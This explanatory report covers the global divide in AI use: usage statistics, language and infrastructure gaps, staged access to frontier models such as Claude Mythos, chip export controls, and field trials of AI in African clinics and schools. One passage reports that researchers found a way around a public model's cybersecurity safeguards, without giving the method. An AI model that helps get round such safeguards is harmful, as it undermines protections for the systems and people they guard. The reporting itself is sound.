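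Microsoft's data are weakest for the poorest countries. Most people in Africa go online by phone, and Microsoft's software runs mainly on computers, so its estimates there probably rely more on the adjustments than on observation. Twelve West African countries, including Ghana, Nigeria and Niger, all have a figure of 9.3 percent for late 2025 and 8.7 percent for six months earlier. Another eight African countries all have 6.8 percent. Microsoft presumably made one estimate for each region and applied it to every country there, so these data can't show whether Ghanaians use AI more than Nigeriens do. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

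The first row of the table covers six months, while the others each cover three. If Microsoft counts everyone who used AI at any time in the period, the first row will include more occasional users, so real growth in 2026 was faster than the table suggests.

### How much they use it

A person who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user in Microsoft's data, and so does a programmer who works with one all day. Anthropic's data come closer to measuring the amount of use. For Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the company analysed a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from August 2025. They calculated an index for each country:

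usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

One index compares each country's use of Claude with what its population would suggest, and a score of 1 means the two match. Israel had the highest score, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57 and Australia at 4.10. Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Appel and colleagues found that the index correlates strongly with national income.

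On this index, Singapore uses Claude 17 times as much per person as India. In Microsoft's data for late 2025, Singapore had only about four times as many AI users per person. Part of the difference may be that the average Singaporean user talks to a chatbot more often. But the index counts only Claude, which appeals especially to programmers and other professionals, and misses the use of free rivals. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, two to four times as much as people in other regions, so Claude's figures probably exaggerate how little Africans use AI.

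Income explains a lot of the gap. Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity adjusts for income, and the same can be done roughly for India and the United States. Americans accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use and Indians for 7.2 percent. India has about four and a half times as many working-age people, so use per working-age person was about 13 times as high in the United States. American incomes were about nine times India's in 2017, the latest year quoted earlier. Relative to income, India used Claude about two-thirds as much as the United States did.

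The same calculation with Microsoft's data gives the opposite result. In late 2025, 28.3 percent of working-age people in the United States and 15.7 percent in India used AI. That is a ratio of 1.8, so relative to income, India had about five times as many users as the United States. Microsoft's measure counts each user once, however much they use AI, so the Claude figure is a better guide to how heavily people use it. But India's enormous software industry makes it unusual among poor countries.

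The most hopeful trend comes from OpenAI, which said in 2025 that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is compatible with Microsoft's claim that AI use was growing almost twice as fast in the North as in the South. Suppose the share of users rises from 2 to 5 percent in a poor country and from 20 to 27 percent in a rich one. The poor country's share has grown by 150 percent and the rich country's by 35 percent, but the rich country has gained 7 percentage points and the poor one only 3.

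It is hard to check how far this growth has narrowed the gap, because OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person but does not publish the rates (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, *The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026). A country can rise in the ranking even while the leaders pull further ahead of it.

### Homework and code

Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use of Claude mostly used it to write software. Coding made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In countries with high use, people used Claude for a wider range of tasks, including education, science and business.

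Daepp and Slaughter found different results for Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot. They sampled up to 250 regular users per country between April and September 2024 and used an AI model to sort 686,722 of their conversations by purpose. The model's labels matched a human reviewer's about as often as two human reviewers' labels matched each other.

Schoolwork was the most common main purpose for using Copilot in two-thirds of countries, and it made up a larger share of use in poorer ones. The rank correlation between schoolwork's share and income per person was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the share was always higher in the poorer of any two countries. The correlation was −0.38 for paid work and job-hunting and 0.69 for leisure, which made up a larger share of use in richer countries.

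The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a free chatbot attracts students and Claude attracts programmers. Both also cover only people who had started using AI. In countries where few people use it, those who do are likely to be unusually educated, and their habits may be a poor predictor of how others there will use it later.

Still, Daepp and Slaughter's result is the reverse of what researchers found in the early years of the internet, when less advantaged users spent more of their time online on social media and entertainment. If poor countries benefit less from AI, it probably won't be because their early users used it mainly for entertainment. The result doesn't show whether students who ask a chatbot about homework learn anything.

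Appel and colleagues also found that people in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a whole task, rather than learn from it or work through the task with it step by step, even after accounting for the kinds of tasks they had. Among all Claude users, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months, perhaps partly because the model had become better at finishing tasks alone. Delegation therefore shouldn't be read as a less advanced way of using AI.

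### Firms that match America and firms that lag

The World Bank reports that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches the US rate. It also reports that developing countries still lag in business adoption of AI, which at first seems inconsistent.

Both can be true because "adoption" covers very different uses. A shopkeeper who drafts messages with a free chatbot has adopted AI, and so has a bank that uses it to decide on every loan. Two countries could have the same adoption rate, say 20 of every 100 firms, even if 12 of those 20 have built AI into their products in one country and only 3 have in the other. The Bank finds such differences between countries, with wider gaps for more complex kinds of adoption, and also between small and large firms. Comin and Mestieri criticised older counts of adopters for missing these differences in use.

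The firms in the comparison may also be unrepresentative. Business surveys usually leave out unregistered firms, which employ most workers in many poor countries and rarely have much software.

According to the World Bank, firms that already had other digital technologies adopted AI quickly. More productive firms, and those with a record of innovation and better access to markets, were more likely to adopt it and to use it in sophisticated ways. So a national adoption rate that matches America's could come mostly from firms that were already doing well. Middle-income countries trail high-income countries only slightly in AI-related activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

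### Jobs that AI can help with

A country of farmers has less use for a chatbot than a country of accountants. Murugan and colleagues tried to measure this for 141 countries. They began with estimates of how much of the work in each occupation AI could speed up, which the International Labour Organization derived partly from asking 1,640 Polish workers about 2,861 tasks. They then averaged these scores, weighting each occupation by the number of people who do it:

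national exposure = Σ (workers in occupation × exposure of occupation) ÷ all workers

AI exposure was highest in Luxembourg (0.37), which has many bankers and lawyers, and lowest in Burundi (0.14), where most people farm for their own food. White-collar work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. A country's share of white-collar jobs predicts its exposure almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because both figures come from the same list of occupations. National income predicts exposure somewhat less well.

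Exposure also predicts how much people use AI. In countries where the score was 0.10 higher, the share of working-age people using AI was 19 percentage points higher by Microsoft's measure, and Claude use per person was 12 times as high.

That second figure is too large for job mix alone to explain. On the fitted line, Luxembourg would use Claude about 300 times as much per person as Burundi, but its jobs are only 2.6 times as exposed to AI. Countries with many office workers also have more money, better internet connections and more schooling, so the link between exposure and use partly reflects these differences. The World Bank likewise finds that lower exposure explains only part of developing countries' lag.

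The scores also assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. A clerk in Warsaw who spends the day at a computer gets the same score as a clerk in Bujumbura who keeps a paper ledger, so the method probably overstates how much AI can do in poor countries today.

This explanation is less encouraging for poor countries than a lack of access would be, because a government can lower the price of data in a few years, but moving millions of people out of farming takes decades. Having so many farmers would matter less if AI became good at physical work, or if it helped farmers in ways that a list of office tasks leaves out.

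### Languages

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the AI models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them. They ranked the languages by number of models. Among the top 116, the number of models roughly halves each time the rank doubles, so the 40th language has about half as many as the 20th. Below that, the number falls by more than two-thirds each time the rank doubles. Nearly all of the top 116 are official languages of a country or an international body.

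The number of speakers accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in how many AI models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million in West Africa. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages with the fewest models gained about four.

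These counts show where developers have put their effort, and Occhini and colleagues note that they don't measure quality. The counts are also a poor guide to the big commercial chatbots. One large model can handle dozens of languages, so an Igbo speaker doesn't necessarily need a model made for Igbo, though chatbots perform worse in languages with little text online.

People seem to switch to English when chatbots handle their own language badly. Daepp and Slaughter found far more English in chatbot conversations from Asia and Africa than the languages spoken there would suggest, especially where chatbots performed poorly in the local language. Switching doesn't help people who don't know English, and in most poor countries they already tend to be poorer than those who do.

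Language seems to have a moderate effect on how much a country uses AI. Countries whose main languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of the others. But Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that countries with poorly served languages use AI only about 20 percent less than expected given their wealth, population and internet access. Most of the twofold difference therefore comes from other disadvantages those countries share.

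AI use in South Korea rose as models got better at Korean. On a Korean university entrance test, OpenAI's older free model scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, the latter figure according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to better Korean, but also to new government policies and a craze for turning photos into cartoons with ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much language contributed. South Koreans also already had fast internet and good phones. A better Igbo model would reach far fewer people until more Igbo speakers had them too.

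### Electricity, devices and cost

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people, almost half of humanity, lack the basics they need to use AI. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft blames the gap between the Global North and South mainly on unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity.

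A rough calculation suggests that internet access alone could account for about half of the difference in AI use between the North and the South. If 95 percent of people in the North and 70 percent in the South were online, about 30 percent of internet users in the North would use AI, and about 23 percent of those in the South. The North's rate would then be 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times when people who are offline are included. However, Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so its data are bound to show some link between the two.

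Many people who have a phone can't use a chatbot on it. According to the World Bank, far more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than own a smartphone, and in low-income countries many have no phone at all. For people who have a suitable device, free chatbots have removed part of the cost of using AI. But a paid subscription at $20 a month takes 0.4 percent of an annual income of $60,000 and 24 percent of an annual income of $1,000. If the best models remain available only at such prices, people in poor countries may have AI but keep using weaker versions, much as late adopters of older technologies did.

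Firms that have not adopted AI give somewhat different reasons from households. They mainly told the World Bank that they didn't know enough about it and that it cost too much. Governments in developing countries name skills and internet connections as the main obstacles for front-line services such as clinics, and poor data for work behind the scenes. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions as obstacles. Cheaper phones and free chatbots would do little to improve management or institutions, which may be why the gap is widest in complex uses that require a firm or ministry to reorganise its work.

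## Who gets the most capable AI first

Figures on how many people use AI don't show how capable their models are. The most capable models reach people in stages, and most of those stages have become short. American companies now usually sell their best public models in most countries on the day they release them at home. But in 2026, the least restricted versions went mainly to American organisations first, and a government order made even a public version unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks.

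### From the laboratory to the public

A company's own staff use a new model first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Companies seldom publish the date when internal use begins, so outsiders can rarely measure how long staff have a model before the public does.

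Selected partners usually get access next. OpenAI gave GPT-4 early to several companies and to the government of Iceland, which wanted the model to handle Icelandic better. Paying customers follow, then people who use a free version. Eventually another developer publishes an open-weight model that is about as good.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| End of training to paying customers | GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months |
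| Selected partners to general release | Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Paying to free users of ChatGPT | GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 2023–24 | 14 months |
| Paying to free users of ChatGPT | o1-preview to o3-mini, 2024–25 | under 5 months |
| Paying to free users of ChatGPT | GPT-5, 2025 | same day |
| Closed model to similar open-weight model | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1, 2023–24 | 16 months |
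| Closed model to similar open-weight model | o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, 2024–25 | 4 months |

These times are approximate, because somebody has to judge when two models are equally good. The order also varies. Microsoft's Bing offered a version of GPT-4 for free in early 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 eleven days before OpenAI gave free users o3-mini.

Free users also get to use a model much less than paying users. When OpenAI released GPT-5, free users could send it about ten messages every five hours. In July 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of only its more expensive subscriptions, and people on the cheaper plans had to buy credits to use it. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic had meant to remove the model from all subscriptions because it worried about computing capacity, but competition from OpenAI made this untenable.

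The best AI subscriptions are far too expensive for most of the world. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations target for broadband, that it cost at most 2 percent of average income, to AI subscriptions. By that standard, a $20 monthly plan is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year, and a $200 plan where it is at least $120,000. The essay found no country that met the higher threshold. In Uganda, a year of the $200 plan costs more than the average annual income. More than eighty economies have average incomes above $12,000, so the essay seems too pessimistic when it says that only a handful of countries can afford the $20 plan.

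### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was instead giving it to a group of technology and cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important systems. About 50 organisations, most of them American, got the model through this programme, Project Glasswing. They included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was little obstacle for them.

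Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was for some time the only known user of Anthropic's Mythos model outside the United States, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, or at least a briefing on Anthropic's findings. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reports.

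About three weeks after the launch, the White House opposed a plan to widen access to 120 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* attributes this to the risk of misuse and a concern that Anthropic was short of computing power. Such a shortage would resemble that of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of these countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also on the list.

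Officially, Anthropic chose these organisations because of the harm an attack on them could do, not by nationality. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large multinational companies, which are mostly based in rich countries. People elsewhere gain something too, because a bank in Ghana may run software that one of the partners has repaired, but the bank can't use the model to check its own systems.

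A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

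The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do everything dangerous that the method exposed.

American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones. The US government had cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions to use it by 27 June (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. A few early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, had kept the older preview throughout. ENISA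 had lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The news site tbreak reports that only some American organisations could use it at first, while customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy the public Fable 5.1 immediately. Britain's institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations did. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

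ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first partners got it and nine days after Anthropic had replaced it. Three months is very short compared with the delays for railways or telephones. But Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November, so an organisation three months behind would always be using an old one. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so its delay differed between companies.

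In November, Anthropic let organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes for security teams and biologists. At the end of the month, it also offered the model to American public-sector security teams through a government version of Amazon's cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

For most purposes, people without access to Mythos miss very little. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and on a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An accountant in Lagos who can pay for Fable 5.2 has essentially the same AI as an accountant in Chicago. Lack of access to Mythos matters more for cybersecurity and some biological research, where Fable's safeguards block or limit what users can do.

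The June order matters mostly as a precedent. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, at about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Where the computing power is

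Someone in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Tennessee, so a country doesn't need its own data centres to use AI. But it needs a lot of computing power to train advanced models, or to keep a service running if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their combined computing power, China about 15 percent, and all other countries about 10 percent. Per person, the United States had roughly twenty times as much as China. But the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies publish little about their systems, so China's true share could be larger.

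Most countries lack specialised AI data centres, which researchers at the University of Oxford found in only 32 countries in 2025. The World Bank projects that the largest American technology companies will spend more on such facilities than the GDP of many countries.

A more recent comparison suggests that China is still far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. National totals can't be worked out from two sites, since China could have many medium-sized data centres.

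According to Epoch AI, the gap exists because China has abundant energy but not enough good chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

### Controls on exporting chips

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling chips to China that were just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

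A second rule, in October 2023, closed that gap by looking mainly at a chip's processing performance:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip that scores above 4,800 needs an export licence. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (989 × 16). Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, that scores about 2,400. The 2023 rule also required licences for about 40 more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because American officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China.

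In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chip sales by dividing countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips almost freely, about 120 countries would have faced limits, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have got none. The Trump administration scrapped the plan in May, two days before companies had to comply.

Trump's policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them in August in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same performance score as the H100 but more memory, if the US government got 25 percent. A rule of January 2026 let officials approve such sales case by case but kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's government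 has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips they are allowed to buy from Nvidia, because it wants them to use Chinese ones.

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building good models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy the first rule. Smugglers have also brought banned chips into China. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions on models or chips will not fully prevent their spread.

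Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed for similar reasons, but quantity matters more with chips. A company needs a huge number of them to serve hundreds of millions of people, and few factories can make good ones. The export controls on chips therefore seem to have limited how much advanced AI China can use more than they delayed its first use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that a few companies or governments can keep advanced AI to themselves. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, it estimated that the average delay had fallen to about three months. The true delay may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune their models to do well on popular tests.

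*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Tom Uren, 2026) goes further, but its conclusion may be premature for the strongest models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, a long time compared with the roughly ten weeks between Anthropic's own new versions. Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 showed only that the model could reproduce the minor findings in Amazon's report, not that it was as capable as Mythos.

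A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or about eight Nvidia H200 chips. Renting these at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year if run continuously. A rural clinic can't spread this cost over thousands of users as a large company can.

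Most people would therefore pay somebody else to run the model for them. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose a job requires a model to read a million tokens and write 100,000:

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | $37.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $12.00 |
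| Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025 | $0.60 / $2.50 | $0.85 |

For somebody who earns $1,000 a year, the job costs more than four days' income on Fable 5.2 and about a third of a day's income on Kimi. Kimi is older and weaker, so it might need more attempts or fail. Still, the price of the best Claude model fell by about two-thirds in seven months, even though the November model was better.

The World Bank warns that this opportunity may not last, finding that the share of newly released "notable" AI models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. But the share can fall even as the number of open models rises. If developers released 20 notable models one year, 10 of them open, and 40 the next year, 12 of them open, the share would fall from 50 to 30 percent. A poor country also needs only one good open model, whatever share of all models is open.

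A better reason to worry is that the few companies publishing the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, could stop if they decided to charge for their models or if their government told them to.

### Wealth, alliances and policy

Of the 14 countries that the Financial Times named in June, all but India are rich, and all but India and Switzerland are close military partners of the United States, so we can't use the list to separate the effect of wealth from that of alliance. The list is also incomplete. Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries, so a country missing from the list may still be one of them.

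Countries that are rich but not allied with the United States, or allied but not rich, show that neither wealth nor an alliance was enough to get the best treatment. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, but its average income is about $4,500, and it was not among the countries named. Biden's plan for chips put Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the middle group despite their wealth, along with Poland and Portugal, even though both are in NATO.

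The Gulf states show how policy can change a country's position. The United Arab Emirates had plenty of money for chips but needed American permission to buy the best ones. Its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and a Saudi company. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply of chips and other things needed for AI. The World Bank notes that the signatories have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States.

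Such ties don't guarantee access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) made this point on 3 June, and the American order cut off ENISA nine days later. Britain is one of America's closest allies and was the first foreign country with access to Mythos, but it missed the early testing of Mythos 5.1. Rich countries without leading AI companies have started looking for alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes new European Union spending on technology, and French and German intelligence agencies that are changing their software suppliers.

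China is the clearest exception to the idea that the richest countries get the most capable AI first. Its average income is about a sixth of America's at market exchange rates, or about a third after adjusting for China's lower prices, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services there. Yet its companies build the best open-weight models, which puts it ahead of richer countries such as Switzerland and Norway in making AI. China can do this because its total economy is large enough to provide the engineers, money and customers.

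Size may help India too. Before Mythos existed, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) pointed out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and might use this to demand access to the best models. A small, poor country can't bargain in the same way. It can buy the public versions if it can afford them, or use whatever open-weight models others publish.

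## Field experiments with AI in poorer countries

Poor countries are short of many of the skills that AI seems able to supply. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. India has about one farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, and low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. The World Bank argues that a technology tends to help most where what it supplies is scarcest. If so, the same chatbot should do more for a clinic in Kenya than for one in Boston, and AI could help poor countries catch up.

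Researchers in poorer countries have started to give AI to some people at random and compare them with people without it. AI tutoring and eye screening have produced clear gains, but in Kenya, AI advice did not detectably raise businesses' average profits or improve patients' health.

### Business advice in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook ads in 2023. Half got an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. Over the next two months, the researchers asked both groups four times about their revenue and profits.

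On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15 percent, while the rest lost about 8 percent. The final version of the study puts the loss at nearly 10 percent, and the gain is less certain than the difference between the two groups.

Strong and weak business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which loses money if it doesn't bring in enough customers. The stronger owners picked suggestions that fitted their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

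In most earlier experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved about 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled solved about a third more, while the best hardly improved. Support agents get similar questions every day, so the assistant could help weaker agents by drawing on what it had learned from the best agents' answers. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has to judge which of twenty suggestions is worth trying, which weaker owners are less able to do.

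The median Kenyan owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so the results may not hold for a market trader who left school at twelve. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before, and they might have chosen better with practice. A newer trial in Kampala, which Anderson (2026) registered as *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, gives half of the entrepreneurs an AI mentor with the narrower job of helping them understand their customers and find new ones.

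### Tutoring in Nigeria and elsewhere

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an after-school programme in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. They then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

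That test covered AI knowledge and computer skills as well as English, and students who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot had an obvious advantage on the AI and computer parts. They gained 0.21 standard deviations on their ordinary school exam. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more hours of study rather than from AI.

The World Bank collected 17 estimates from six studies of AI tutoring:

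| Country | Kind of tutoring | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths by text message | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | English with Copilot | 0.31 on the trial's own test, 0.21 on the school exam |
| China | Reading with a chatbot | 0.19 for learning words, −0.06 for understanding stories |
| Türkiye | GPT-4 | −0.05 with safeguards, −0.09 without |
| United States | AI reading tutor | 0.55, 0.08, 0.01 and −0.01 on four tests |
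| United States | Human tutors alternating with a computer program | Six estimates from 0.04 to 0.20 |

The average is 0.12, which the Bank equates to at least 0.56 years of schooling. Such conversions are unreliable. The same formula would put the gain in Ghana at 1.7 years, but elsewhere the Bank puts Ghana's gain at nearly one year. Converting gains into years of schooling also makes a programme look better where ordinary schools teach little, because a small gain there equals many months of normal lessons.

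The Turkish students did better while they had the AI, but once the researchers took it away, those who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had one. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this. Teachers supervised the Nigerian programme, and the Bank concludes that AI tutoring works best alongside teachers. It also warns that with so few pilot studies, published results may overstate the average effect.

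### Advice for clinicians

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do in rich countries. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about half of 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi to work with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial covered 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed each for 14 days.

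Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Clinicians with AI did write better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. An earlier comparison of almost 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics also found that clinicians with a similar tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Either these improvements were too small to change many patients' health within two weeks, or part of the improvement was in the notes rather than in the care.

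A trial in Nigeria shows that judging AI advice from patient notes alone can overstate its benefit. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, got feedback from an AI model, and could then revise the plan. The study ran from January to May 2025 and used OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the American Economic Association's trial registry. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections did not show that AI had helped find more cases.

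Health workers in both countries had trouble using the advice. The World Bank says those in Nigeria could not reliably tell good advice from bad. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only about 20 percent and ignored 23 percent. The experts thought clinicians made the right choice about whether to follow the warning in only 28 percent of cases.

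The Kenyan clinics already checked their clinicians' work regularly, so AI might help more in worse clinics. It might also prevent rare disasters that don't show up in an average. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays. The model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the other costs of running the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

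### Screening and medicine supplies

AI has done better in health care when people didn't have to judge its advice. AI can detect eye damage from diabetes in a photograph. According to the World Bank, this let clinics in Bangladesh screen 39.5 percent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients referred to a specialist were 30 percent more likely to go if they got their result from AI than if they had to wait for a person to examine the image. In Sierra Leone, a machine-learning tool that helps distribute medicines raised access to essential medicines by 19 percent.

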